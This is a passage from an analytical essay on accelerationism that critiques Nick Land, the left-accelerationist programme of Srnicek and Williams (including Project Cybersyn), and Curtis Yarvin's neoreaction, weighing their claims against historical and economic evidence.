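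Fisher's charge of stagnation has not held up well for machine intelligence, though. AI has improved very quickly since 2012, through the neural networks that Land favoured. Spike Art Magazine has called the opening of "Meltdown" less a piece of fiction than "an accurate description of the present", citing a Bloomberg graphic on how the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company OpenAI fuel an "AI money machine". The same article also offers some evidence for Fisher's view, describing how AI companies have fallen back on selling attention to advertisers, with feeds of generated video that supply more training data. Fisher and *Anti-Oedipus* would lead one to expect new technology to be used in this old way to keep consumers watching.

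Le objects that companies hold technology back when it threatens their profits. A firm with a profitable product may buy a rival and close it, or leave a patent unused. Land could answer that a faster competitor will eventually overtake such a firm, but this works only where competitors can enter the market. The problem also appears in Land's own "Meltdown", which presents artificial intelligence as a slave that someone owns and keeps locked up. Wark notices that ownership restrains the machine here, and that Land never develops the idea. If owners can lock up an intelligence, then capital in the ordinary sense, meaning property that people own for profit, can slow acceleration as well as drive it.

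Other critics doubt that the outcome is inevitable. Žižek objects that the theory is deterministic because it treats one present tendency as the only possible result. In *Accelerationism Questioned from the Point of View of the Body*, the Italian philosopher Franco Berardi (2013) mainly addresses people who hope that acceleration will bring capitalism down. He argues that it will not, because capital's power does not depend on stability. He also denies that what is possible must happen. This counts against Land too, since self-improving machines could be possible and still never be built.

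Land has a partial defence, because his mechanism does not need everybody to cooperate. If a technology gives an advantage, one company or country is enough to start the race. How well this works depends on the technology. "Meltdown" lists cloning among the things about to "flood in". Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many governments banned human cloning, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. The bans have held because the profit was doubtful and people strongly disliked the idea. AI promises far larger gains, which makes restraint harder, but how much harder depends on incentives and governments and cannot be worked out from the theory in advance.

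Physical limits might also stop the loop. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a Lithuanian article on Land's concept of capital, contrasts his confidence in a coming singularity with the threat of climate crisis. Land allowed for this possibility in "Teleoplexy", where he writes that if research found no singularity on the way, a full explanation would amount to an ecological theory of the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity reshapes the planet.

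### Can anything count against it?

In 2017 Land argued against people who hoped to separate technological acceleration from capitalism. He claimed that whatever can consistently feed acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", and concluded that nobody need take left accelerationism seriously. He calls the distinction between capitalism and technological progress "wholly artificial".

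Suppose a socialist government abolished private companies, and its planners then developed better computers faster than any market had. Most people would call this a counterexample to Land's claim that only capital accelerates, but by his definition the planners would be capital. The definition protects the claim but removes most of its content. If "capital" can include a state without shareholders, markets or wages, the claim no longer gives a reason to favour markets over planning, or to free companies from political restraint as Land wants.

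An older argument of Land's also makes his theory hard to disprove. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes an early text in which Land maintains that capitalism has never existed as a finished system, because politics has always restrained it. This lets him attribute any slowdown to politics and any speed-up to capital. He could make the claim testable by predicting how fast growth should be under a given amount of restraint, so that critics could compare countries or periods, but he offers no such figure.

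At least one version of the theory is falsifiable, however. In "Teleoplexy" Land writes that accelerationism can advance only by tracking the evidence, "whether to confirm or disconfirm" the coming singularity. He says it must eventually measure the process, but admits that prices measure it poorly because they shift with the value of money and with guesses about the future. He also says that companies, states and intelligence agencies respond to more than market signals, and that some of them might abort the singularity in the name of "friendly AI". He grants that left accelerationists could take control of a state and use it to disrupt the process.

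In the 2014 essay, Land therefore treats the outcome as open and accepts that political organisation could change it. Three years later he defined accelerationism in a way that ruled out a left version. The only new evidence he cites for the change is his impression that the left accelerationists had drifted back into traditional socialism.

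## Can technological acceleration be turned against capitalism?

In 2017 Land declared that no left accelerationism would gain serious momentum. He was dismissing a programme that Nick Srnicek, a Canadian political theorist, and Alex Williams had drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis. They had watched the banks survive the crisis and the Occupy protests of 2011 fade without winning any large reform. Their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the legal-theory site Critical Legal Thinking, urged the left to take over modern technology instead of resisting it.

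### The argument of the manifesto

Srnicek and Williams adopt Marx's idea that capitalism develops productive forces and then holds them back, and think it has reached the second stage. Companies fight over patents, as Apple and Samsung were doing over phones when the manifesto came out, and sell endless versions of the same product. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that people would eventually work three hours a day. Output per person has grown about as much as he expected, but working hours have fallen far less, and Srnicek and Williams complain that work now spreads into the rest of life.

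They also accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, but always toward profit, and people have no say in its direction. The acceleration they want is "navigational" and would involve finding out where else technology could go.

The progress of AI counts against this charge of stagnation, and against Fisher's. But Srnicek and Williams also made a weaker claim, that capitalism directs technology toward "needlessly narrow ends", and AI companies' reliance on advertising supports it.

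They blame the left for leaving all this unchallenged. By "folk politics" they mean a preference for the local, the immediate and the face-to-face, as when people camp in a city square and make every decision in a general assembly. They think it can win small spaces for a while but cannot deal with a financial system that operates everywhere at once. Franco Berardi, who believes acceleration only strengthens capital, drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to *Critique of Accelerationism*, he recommends ironic detachment, the cultivation of taste, and therapy.

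The task, then, is to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics, which the manifesto calls "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism". In *No Speed Limit*, Shaviro responds to the poet Audre Lorde's claim that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house by asking what follows if those are the only tools available.

Srnicek and Williams want the left to copy the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of free-market thinkers founded by Friedrich Hayek in 1947. Its members spent decades building think tanks and had policies ready when the crises of the 1970s led governments to look for new ones. Their manifesto also calls for popular control of the media and an alliance of workers in insecure jobs, but it does not explain how to achieve either. Wark (2013), in *Critique of the Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, praised it for raising climate change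 in its second paragraph but called it "a rather old-fashioned text".

### Project Cybersyn

Srnicek and Williams cite Project Cybersyn, a computer system that Chile's socialist government began to build in 1971, as an example of the experiments they want. They say it had a democratic platform built into the technology itself. The British left-wing magazine Red Pepper (2013) called it "a real-world example of post-capitalist planning". The history only partly supports these descriptions.

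Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970, promising to bring in socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and it was struggling to run them. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how the government sought help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, had read Beer's books and wrote to invite him.

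Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her later book, also describes the four parts of Beer's design. Telex machines, which exchange typed messages over telephone lines, would link the nationalised firms to Santiago. The team found 400 machines that the previous government had left in storage. A program called Cyberstride would check the firms' figures on the one mainframe computer available to the project, and an economic simulator would let officials try out policies in advance. The officials would meet in an operations room with large buttons instead of keyboards, so that workers' committees could use it too.

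Suppose a cement works that normally makes 1,000 tonnes a day reports 700. If it reports 990 and 1,010 over the next two days, the drop was temporary. If it reports 705 and 695, the factory has a lasting problem. Reports of 950, 900 and 850 on successive days suggest a steady decline. Cyberstride used statistical forecasting to distinguish these patterns. Under Beer's rules, the factory then had some time to fix the problem itself, and its superiors would hear about it only if it failed.

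Little of this worked as planned. The statistician Cosma Shalizi went through Medina's book and the technical papers for his notes, *Project Cybersyn* (2022). He found that the staff alerted the factory, the telex room and the project's director at the same time, which removed the factory's protection. Cyberstride's results came too late to be useful. The operations room never went into service, and its screens showed slides that designers had drawn by hand.

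The telex network did prove useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to halt the economy and prepare the way for a coup. Flores set up an emergency centre that handled 2,000 messages a day about blocked roads, fuel and supplies. Medina quotes an official who credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers.

Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure how much difference the network made. The strike cut industrial output by roughly 9 percent. Edwards took monthly figures for 20 industries and estimated how far each should have fallen without transport. The four industries that the government had given priority beat his estimates by an average of 17 index points. But when he assigned the priority label at random, about one draw in ten produced a gap between priority and other industries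 at least as large as the real one. The protected industries also tended to have state owners, simple supply chains and help from the army, so their better results cannot all be credited to the network. Food and drink, which needed coordination most, got no measurable protection.

The strike ended after Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet. The network had given him time, and it kept supplying daily reports based on figures a few days old. The government had previously waited six months for such figures. During a second strike, in August 1973, the network could not stop attacks on trucks and trains. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende, and the project ended with his government.

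Cybersyn shows that a fairly poor country under an American financial blockade could build a fast reporting system in about a year. It offers little evidence about planning, which requires deciding how much cement to make and whether to use it for houses or dams. Its Cyberstride software could warn an official that cement output had fallen, but it could not work out what to give up to restore it. Shalizi calls the system "simply a non-starter" as a replacement for markets.

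A supermarket chain may be a better example for the manifesto's purpose. The critic Fredric Jameson argued that Walmart's distribution system could serve communism, and Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski developed the idea in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). Walmart's managers move goods from warehouse to shop by instruction, not through a market. But the company also learns what goods are worth from suppliers who charge competitive prices and customers who can shop elsewhere. A fully planned economy would need another source for that information.

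Cybersyn's design was also easy to separate from its politics. According to Medina, members of Chile's opposition parties congratulated Beer on the design while rejecting workers' participation, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. This supports the manifesto's claim that people can put a technology to new purposes, but dictatorships can do so as well as socialists.

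### The four demands

In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams turned from the planned economy to policies that a government could begin under capitalism. They made four demands: automate as much work as possible, shorten the working week and share the remaining work, pay everyone a generous, unconditional basic income, and weaken the work ethic.

The demands depend on one another. Automation would leave many people with nothing to live on unless they received a basic income, which in turn might leave nobody to clean the hospitals if that work had not been automated. The work ethic matters because voters who think people must earn their living are unlikely to accept the other changes.

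Srnicek and Williams also expect higher wages to speed up automation. Suppose a robot costs $15 an hour to run and a warehouse worker earns $12, so the employer keeps the worker. If a basic income lets people turn down bad jobs and the wage has to rise to $18, the robot becomes cheaper. The displaced worker still has the basic income, which taxes on the extra output can help fund. By introducing a basic income, a government would deliberately start a positive feedback loop in which scarcer labour and better machines drive each other.

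There is some evidence for the first half of this mechanism. In Britain in the 2000s, hand car washes with very low-paid workers replaced many automatic ones. So firms under capitalism do not always choose machines, and higher wages would probably have kept more automatic washes in business.

The second half depends on tax revenue. A basic income of $12,000 a year for 50 million adults costs $600 billion a year before any savings on other benefits. If the owners of the robots can move their profits abroad, a single country may not be able to raise that much. Srnicek and Williams have no quick solution, which is one reason they emphasize winning the argument over decades, as the Mont Pelerin Society did.

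Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams dropped the word "accelerationism" from their book *Inventing the Future*. Srnicek told the Guardian in 2017 that the word had become too popularised, and added that "arguing for a shorter working week is arguing for people's lives to slow down." They still wanted technology to develop faster, but as a means of giving people more time.

### Remaking human beings

The manifesto also calls for "a Promethean politics of maximal mastery over society and its environment", named after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. The philosopher Ray Brassier defended this attitude in "Prometheanism and Its Critics", in the 2014 anthology *#Accelerate*. He was answering the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who fears that people upset a necessary balance between what they make and what they are simply given, such as birth, illness and death.

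Brassier replies that the line between the made and the given is arbitrary. Smallpox was once part of the human condition, until doctors eradicated it. He thinks that anyone who declares a present limit sacred is relying on the religious idea that someone set the limit for a purpose. He defines Prometheanism as the claim that there is "no reason to assume a predetermined limit" to how people can transform themselves and their world. This removes one objection to altering human beings but leaves others, such as danger, cost and lack of consent.

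Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, went further in "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014). He holds that being human means being able to give reasons and respond to them, and that reasons commit people to more than they intend. For example, someone who declares that all persons have equal rights may later have to admit that this includes women and slaves. Taking humanity seriously therefore obliges people to keep revising their idea of what it is, and the result may look nothing like us. He calls this inhumanism, and regards it as humanism followed through to its consequences.

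Like Land, Negarestani expects present-day human beings to give way to something else, but in his theory reason directs the change, whereas in Land's capital does. The philosophers Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim think the difference is smaller than it looks, because both men put an endless process of revision ahead of the welfare of actual people. Negarestani can reply that any revision needs reasons, and that the suffering it would cause is a reason against it, but his theory does not guarantee that this reason would outweigh the others.

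Laboria Cuboniks, a feminist collective, applied a similar outlook to gender in *Xenofeminism: A Politics for Alienation* (2015). Its members observe that people have long appealed to nature to justify subordinating women and mistreating anyone who seems unnatural. They reject all such appeals, including those of the many radicals who respond with a better account of what is natural, and end their manifesto with "If nature is unjust, change nature!" They want gender to stop deciding who has power, and they expect this to produce a greater variety of sexes and bodies. They are also interested in hormones that people can obtain and use without a doctor's permission.

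Helen Hester, a member of the collective, later discussed the Del-Em as an example. Californian feminists made this device in 1971 from a jar, a syringe and tubing, and used it to end early pregnancies when abortion was illegal in most American states. The women repurposed medical technology, but they did so in small self-help groups, which Srnicek and Williams might have called folk politics. The example suggests that local action can sometimes get results that large organisations will not.

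### Can technology be separated from capital?

Land told the Guardian in 2017 that the idea of separating "self-propelling technology" from capitalism was "a deep theoretical error". In an essay that Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted, he describes the manifesto as an implicit call for "a new Leninism without the NEP", with Chile as the illustration. The NEP (New Economic Policy) was Lenin's partial return to markets in 1921, after central control had helped to ruin the Soviet economy. Land means that even Lenin needed capitalism to revive production.

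Land defines capital so broadly that no evidence could refute this claim, but evidence can count for or against the narrower claim that markets sustain innovation better than planners do. Some evidence favours the left. The American military paid for the network that became the internet, and a researcher at CERN, a public physics laboratory, invented the World Wide Web. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. By the end of the 1960s, however, Soviet planners had given up on their own computer designs and decided to copy an IBM machine.

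The record suggests that states can start new technologies and carry out large projects with clear goals. Competing companies have usually been better at the many small improvements that follow, and the left accelerationists have not shown how a planned economy would do as well. This objection is weaker against the four demands, because a country could adopt them while keeping markets.

### Would experts rule?

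Noys (2022), in *Accelerationism*, sees a risk of "technocratic elitism" in left accelerationism. Culp (2018), in *Accelerationism and the Need for Speed*, uses the phrase "technocratic anti-communism" to criticize accelerationists who carefully select which parts of capitalism to keep. Both criticisms have some basis in Srnicek and Williams's manifesto, where they write that secrecy and exclusion "have their place" in politics, and that democracy should be defined by its goal, "collective self-mastery", and not by voting or assemblies.

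Williams and Srnicek say that the public must control any central authority, and they want many kinds of organisation to exist beside it. They could also reply that experts already run much of a market economy, from central banks to credit-scoring companies. But if democracy is defined by its goal, someone has to judge whether society has reached that goal, and the manifesto provides no way to remove planners who judge badly. Cybersyn had the same problem. Beer had reserved the top level of his diagram of the system for the president, but when he reached it in his explanation, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

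### Whose technology, and whose labour?

Yuk Hui, the Hong Kong philosopher who called Deng Xiaoping an accelerationist, argues in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) that accelerationists wrongly treat the Greek myth of Prometheus, and the European idea of mastery over nature that goes with it, as the truth about technology everywhere. He uses the word "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture connects its tools to its moral and cosmic order, and he thinks cultures have done this differently. One example is the butcher Ding in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, whose knife has stayed sharp for nineteen years because he follows the natural gaps in the ox instead of hacking through bone. Hui thinks a movement that spreads one model of technology worldwide in the name of liberation continues colonialism.

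Left accelerationists can answer that a vaccine or a power station works the same way in Shanghai and London. Hui does not deny this. He asks what people build and what they think it is for. The manifesto is vulnerable to that question because "maximal mastery" is only one possible aim. But Hui has found it harder to say what a modern industry based on a different cosmotechnics would look like.

The American artist and critic Aria Dean raised a different objection in "Notes on Blacceleration" (2017). Accelerationists of all kinds ask what will happen when capital dissolves the human being, and they usually start from a free person who sells labour for a wage. Dean points out that enslaved Africans were already capital. Their owners bought, mortgaged and insured them. People had been commodities for centuries before Land presented the idea as a shock from the future. Slavery also belongs in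 the history that accelerationists take from Marx, since slaves in the American South grew most of the cotton used by the Manchester spinners in his 1848 speech.

The manifesto mentions colonies and racism, but only as features of the mid-twentieth-century factory economy. If Dean is right, they were part of how capitalism began, and a theory that leaves them out will misjudge which parts of capitalism's inheritance are worth keeping. *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State*, an essay in the Canadian art magazine Fillip, shows the problem in the present by contrasting the sewing machines of sweatshops with the terminals of high-frequency traders. A plan to repurpose "existing infrastructure" has to cover both, and a shorter week for office workers in London may depend on long hours for garment workers in Dhaka. *Inventing the Future* partly addresses this with a chapter on the growing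 number of people who live outside formal waged work.

### After the manifesto

The programme came closest to power in Britain, where the Labour Party promised in 2019 to cut the average full-time week to 32 hours within a decade, with no loss of pay. Labour lost that year's election heavily. In a British trial of shorter hours at full pay in 2022, 56 of the 61 participating companies decided to continue, but they had all volunteered, so the result may not hold for other employers. In *After Work* (2023), Hester and Srnicek extended the argument to the home, where washing machines and vacuum cleaners saved less time over a century than people expected, partly because standards of cleanliness rose.

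Srnicek has otherwise moved from what the left should do with technology to who owns it. *Platform Capitalism* (2017) explains how companies such as Google and Uber profit by standing between groups of users and collecting data from both sides. Wark's *Lifted AF*, a September 2026 review of the book *Exocapitalism*, still lists Srnicek's "platform" among the main ways to understand such companies. *Exocapitalism*, by Marek Poliks and Roberto Alonso Trillo, argues that capital now tends toward software rather than making goods, and toward as little involvement with workers as possible. If that is right, a government that took over a software company would gain contracts, code and a brand, but few factories to repurpose.

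Srnicek's essay "Data, Compute, Labour" applies the question of ownership to AI. Many critics thought the largest companies would dominate AI because they held the most data. Srnicek argued that computing power and skilled staff mattered more. Training a large model takes many expensive chips, few organisations can afford them, and researchers go to the organisations that have them. If so, forcing companies to share their data would do little to weaken their dominance.

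Nick Srnicek's latest book, *Silicon Empires* (2025), follows the contest over AI among the largest technology companies and between the United States and China. The manifesto he wrote with Alex Williams said the left needed funding and suggested governments, trade unions and individual donors as sources. Anyone who wanted to repurpose AI today would have to pay for data centres and replace the chips every few years.

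## How did acceleration become an argument against democracy?

While left accelerationists want the public to own more of the economy, Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer, proposed that investors should own the state. Starting in 2007, he set out the idea on his blog, Unqualified Reservations, under the name Mencius Moldbug, and it became the founding doctrine of neoreaction. Nick Land took it up in Shanghai. According to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, the New Yorker's profile of Land, his long 2012 essay gave the movement a philosophical grounding and its other name, the Dark Enlightenment. Yarvin mostly wanted orderly government, while Land wanted to stop democracy from holding back capitalism.

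### A state with shareholders

Emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025) explains that Yarvin's first post treated violence as an engineering problem instead of a moral one. He argued that people fight when nobody is sure who controls what, so he wanted rules that settle the question. He rejected redistribution toward equal shares because he thought nobody knew how to carry it out and the result would not last. He proposed instead that whoever holds power now should receive formal title to it.

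*Against political freedom* (2007), a post on the blog Unqualified Reservations, named this system neocameralism, after cameralism, the governing philosophy of Frederick the Great's Prussia. It describes a state as "a business which owns a country". Investors hold tradable shares and elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers and have no vote.

Yarvin's example is a state funded by a property tax. Suppose the land and buildings of a small country are worth $100 billion and the tax is fixed by contract at 2 percent, so the state takes in $2 billion a year. If a corrupt police force drives people away and property values drop by a tenth, the state loses $200 million a year and its share price falls. This gives the directors a reason to keep the streets safe and to keep their promises. Yarvin concludes that residents could think and write whatever they liked,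 because nobody could use politics to threaten the government.

He also has to explain the dictatorships of the twentieth century. He classes fascism and communism with democracy because all three claim to act for the people. He finds it hard to imagine the First World War in a world where the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs still reigned, but all three dynasties were reigning in 1914 and sent conscript armies into the war. Blaming democracy for the century's worst dictatorships also makes government without elections look much safer than it has been.

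### The Cathedral

Yarvin thinks elected politicians do not really govern America. He calls the institutions that shape opinion "the Cathedral", which he defines as "journalism plus academia" in a passage quoted in Daily Kos' *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022). Tablet adds the federal bureaucracy, which he thinks works in tandem with the press and universities, although no central organisation connects them. In his view, professors and journalists decide what respectable people may believe, and officials who keep their jobs after every election turn it into policy. Yarvin traces these beliefs to the Puritans of New England and regards progressive politics as Protestantism without God.

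Moldbug Abridged, a condensed version of his early posts, argues that trying to repair the government by democratic means is futile, partly because members of Congress win re-election 98 percent of the time and the White House has little influence at home.

American professors and journalists do lean strongly to the left, and civil servants outlast presidents. But Donald Trump won in 2016 even though most newspapers that endorsed a candidate opposed him. The 2024 election also changed quite a lot. In 2025 his second administration dismissed tens of thousands of civil servants and froze research grants at leading universities.

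### A brake that grows with the engine

In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), Land quotes Yarvin's plan at length and approves of it, but gives a different reason for wanting it. He argues that industry came before mass voting, and that voters then used their power to divide up what industry produced. He sums this up as "Democracy consumes progress". In his account, growth under democracy follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off.

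A small change to the formula for positive feedback produces such a curve. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and would grow by 10 percent at each step, but a brake takes one percentage point off the growth rate for every 100 units of size. Then

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ · (1.1 − *x*ₙ/10,000)

The multiplier is 1.09 at the start, 1.05 when the quantity reaches 500, and exactly 1 at 1,000. Growth stops there because the force limiting it has become as strong as the force driving it, which hasn't weakened.

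Land describes this mechanism in a later blog post, reproduced as *Re-accelerationism* on the personal website Neon Vagabond. He calls neoreaction "Accelerationism with a flat tire". He argues that a decelerator, which he identifies with the Cathedral, drains momentum from industrial capitalism and uses it to expand itself, and that people call the result progress. He wants to remove the decelerator to allow the runaway growth of machine intelligence, and he says it is not obvious that monarchs have any part to play in this. In the 1990s he had expected governments to fail to hold capitalism back, and he now needed to explain why they had succeeded.

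Put together, Yarvin's and Land's case rests on four premises:

1. Voters reward politicians who spend now and leave the bill for later.
2. The spending slows investment and invention.
3. Rulers who owned the state would plan for the long term.
4. People can leave a badly run state, which keeps its owners honest.

If all four are true, replacing elected governments with owned ones should speed up technology.

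### Do elections make governments short-sighted?

Land takes this premise from Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German-born libertarian economist. Hoppe compares a king, who owns his country and can leave it to his son, with an elected politician, who only has the use of it for a few years. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and will add $10 million a year to the state's revenue forever. To an owner who discounts the future at 5 percent a year, that income is worth $10 million/0.05 = $200 million, twice the programme's cost. A minister who expects to leave office in four years will see at most $40 million of the revenue and may prefer a tax cut before the election.

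Politicians do behave like this, for example over pension reform. But voters outlive a term of office and many have children, so they have reason to think further ahead. Norwegian voters have let one government after another put the country's oil income into a fund now worth well over a trillion dollars. Rulers who face no elections can be just as short-sighted. Argentina's generals, who held power from 1976 to 1983, left the country with a foreign debt about five times as large as the one they had inherited. Yarvin says that dictators grab what they can because a rival may replace them at any time. By his own account, then, a ruler's foresight depends on being secure in power, and few rulers without elections have been.

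Land's favourite example is Greece. Sharing a currency with Germany allowed Greek governments to borrow at nearly German interest rates, so they never faced the rising rates that would have signalled overspending. He is right that this signal was missing, but private investors, not Greek voters, set those rates.

### Does public spending slow invention?

American governments spent less than a tenth of national income in 1900 and spend more than a third of it today. Over the same period, income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year. If a larger state slowed growth, growth should have fallen steadily. It did slow after the early 1970s, as Land's argument would predict, but by then the state had already expanded greatly during decades of fast growth. Swedish governments spend about half of national income, and Sweden regularly ranks near the top internationally for innovation.

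Econlib (2008) reports Yarvin's reply. He argues that without technical progress, the twentieth century looks like "an almost pure century of disaster". He thinks better machines have hidden the decay of government. He is also confident that if the America of 1908 reappeared in 2008, it would be the world's leading industrial power within a decade.

Nobody can run either experiment. Anyone who makes this reply also concedes that technology kept advancing while democratic governments grew, which Land's brake was supposed to prevent. They also treat progress as separate from government, although governments paid for much of it, including radar and early computers.

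### Would an owner do better?

The nearest thing to Yarvin's joint-stock state was the East India Company, whose shareholders elected its directors. It took over the tax revenues of Bengal in 1765, and its officials kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1770, which killed millions. The company raised its dividend to 12.5 percent in 1771 and had to ask the British government for a rescue the next year. King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908 and did not have to face elections. He made his money by forcing its people to collect rubber under threat of mutilation and death.

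Defenders can answer that Leopold could not sell shares and that the company's officials were robbing it. But even a well-managed company could have reason to harm its residents. The Seasteading Institute, which promotes self-governing settlements at sea, quotes Yarvin as saying that his republic would operate "for the exclusive benefit of its shareholders". Suppose a disabled resident pays $2,000 a year in tax and costs $20,000 a year in care. The shareholders gain if that person disappears. In 2008, Yarvin joked about turning unproductive residents into biodiesel, then proposed sealing them in cells with a virtual-reality interface.

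Yarvin also needed a way to stop the chief executive from ignoring the board. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* explains that Apple's managers pay dividends because the American government would punish them if they kept the money, but a sovereign company has no government above it. Yarvin's solution was to put cryptographic locks on every weapon, down to small arms, and give the board a code that overrides the chief executive's. The board could then disable the guns of soldiers who sided with a rebellious chief executive.

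In 2009 a commenter on Econlib asked whether this was worth the risk. He pointed out that American generals do not fight over the state, because everyone expects everyone else to obey the elected government. Yarvin replied that "technology obviates loyalty". But the engineers who write and maintain the locks would then be the people to bribe or threaten. Even a neoreactionary blogger concedes, in Anomaly UK's *Checked Power* (2016), that shareholder control absolutely depends on the scheme.

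Yarvin has since stopped insisting on these safeguards. Astral Codex Ten lists sixteen conditions he once set for a reactionary government, including a board that could dismiss the ruler, and finds that the Trump administration he now encourages meets none of them.

### Can people leave?

Land's formula for the new state is "No voice, free exit". The terms "voice" and "exit" come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed in 1970 that unhappy customers can complain or go elsewhere. Yarvin planned a world of tens or hundreds of thousands of small countries, which he called Patchwork. Competition for residents would discipline the countries' owners as competition for customers disciplines shops.

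The anarchist writer Kevin Carson objects that people without capital could only choose which lord would rule them. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* asks who would guarantee the right to leave, since shareholders with enough votes could abolish it. They might well want to if too many residents left. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because about three million people had already left, many of them young and skilled.

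Leaving is also expensive, and another country has to let you in. Fewer than 4% of people live outside the country where they were born. Hong Kong was one of Yarvin's models of good government without democracy. After Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020, more than 100,000 people moved to Britain. They could go because Britain, a democracy, gave them visas, and their departure did not restore the freedoms they had lost in Hong Kong.

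Land's own table of regimes undercuts the case for giving up voice. He rates the chance of exit as equally high under authoritarian capitalism and social democracy, and social democracy also gives people a voice.

### What happens to growth when countries democratise

The central claim, that democracy is a brake, can be tested fairly directly. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. They classified countries as democratic or not by combining several existing ratings, to reduce the effect of errors in any one of them.

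Countries often democratise after an economic slump and would have recovered anyway, so a simple comparison would mislead. Acemoglu and colleagues compared each country with its own past and accounted for how its output had moved in the years before it democratised. They also used regional waves of democratisation, such as the one in Latin America in the 1980s, because a country is more likely to democratise when its neighbours do, whatever the state of its own economy.

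*Democracy Does Cause Growth* found that after around 25 years, democratisation raises GDP per person about 20 percent above what it would have been under a dictatorship. That adds roughly 0.7 of a percentage point to growth each year. The effect was similar in rich and poor countries, and it seemed to come from more investment, schooling and health care. Daron Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review's *Democracy dividend* that democracies also carry out reforms that remove favours dictators gave their cronies.

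The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Eberhardt showed that the results change when he drops a small number of observations. When he let the effect differ between countries, he still found a robust gain, but about half as large. In the example above, that would mean $11,000 instead of $12,000.

Neoreactionaries can reply that these studies compare democracies with real dictatorships, many of them run by thieves, and that nobody has tried neocameralism. That is true, and it limits what we can conclude about Yarvin's plan from the studies. But the studies are still evidence against Land's claim that democracy itself slows growth. If it did, countries that introduced voting should on average have ended up poorer than they were on course to be, but they ended up richer.

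### Singapore and Deng's China

Land prefers to argue from particular cases, such as Singapore and China. His table gives authoritarian capitalism a typical growth rate of 5 to 10 percent and social democracy 0 to 3. He expected China to lead a "Modernity 2.0" if it stayed on course. Their growth has been impressive. Singapore went from poverty to an output per person above America's in about half a century, and China's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades after Deng Xiaoping began his reforms in 1978.

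Part of the gap in Land's table comes from comparing poor countries with rich ones. A poor country can grow faster because it can copy machines that others have invented. Japan grew by about 9 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s while holding free elections. China's growth has slowed to around 5 percent as it has become richer, although it has not become more democratic. Taiwan ended martial law in 1987 and now makes most of the world's most advanced chips, which are needed for the AI that Land has waited for.

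Singapore is also an odd model for someone who wants the state to stop interfering. The government owns most of the land and built the flats where more than three-quarters of citizens live. The country holds regular elections, but the government has made opposition difficult and the same party has always won. Yarvin admits that neither Singapore nor Dubai is a neocameralist paradise.

A supporter of autocracy has to accept the risk of a disastrous ruler along with the chance of a good one. Lee Kuan Yew led Singapore for three decades as it grew rich, but Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for about as long and ruined it. The Chinese Communist Party oversaw both the boom under Deng and, twenty years earlier, a famine under Mao that killed tens of millions. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They found that growth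 often changed markedly after the death of an autocrat, for better or worse, but not after the death of a democratic leader.

### Race

Both men have promoted the idea that races have inherited differences in intelligence or character. In a 2009 post on the Victorian writer Thomas Carlyle, Yarvin wrote that some people are by nature suited to slavery. He thought genes were the simplest explanation for the colonists' belief that Africans made better slaves than Native Americans. Land quotes Yarvin as saying that he is not a white nationalist but is "not exactly allergic to the stuff".

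Several parts of *The Dark Enlightenment* are about race in America. Land treats the belief that all races have equal natural ability as a religious dogma that the Cathedral enforces. He writes that stereotypes are generally accurate as statistics, and that heredity may help to explain why East Asian cities are safe at night. He discusses John Derbyshire, whom the magazine National Review dropped in 2012 after he published advice to his children to avoid black people, and sums up the lesson as "Don't argue, flee". He also mocks neo-Nazis and calls identity politics a game for losers. He ends by looking forward to genetic engineering that would make present racial differences trivial, and quotes a biologist who wanted an elite to redesign its genes and leave the rest of humanity behind as a relic. In a later post he called this outlook, which replaces one hereditary hierarchy with another,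 "hyper-racism".

The evidence on test scores is hard to reconcile with the inherited differences Land hints at. The economist William Dickens and the psychologist James Flynn found that black Americans closed between a quarter and a half of the gap in IQ scores with whites between 1972 and 2002, far too quickly for genes to explain. Land's account of white flight, the move of white families out of American cities, is also incomplete. He describes it as a spontaneous exit, but the historian Richard Rothstein has documented how federal officials paid for much of it by insuring mortgages in new suburbs on condition that the builders sold only to whites. Black families who wanted to make the exit that Land admires could not.

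Race also enters the argument about growth. Below his table of growth rates, Land notes that they all assume a "moderately competent population". Any autocracy's failure can then be blamed on its people, which makes the claim that autocracy is superior very hard to disprove.

### Why did Land change his mind?

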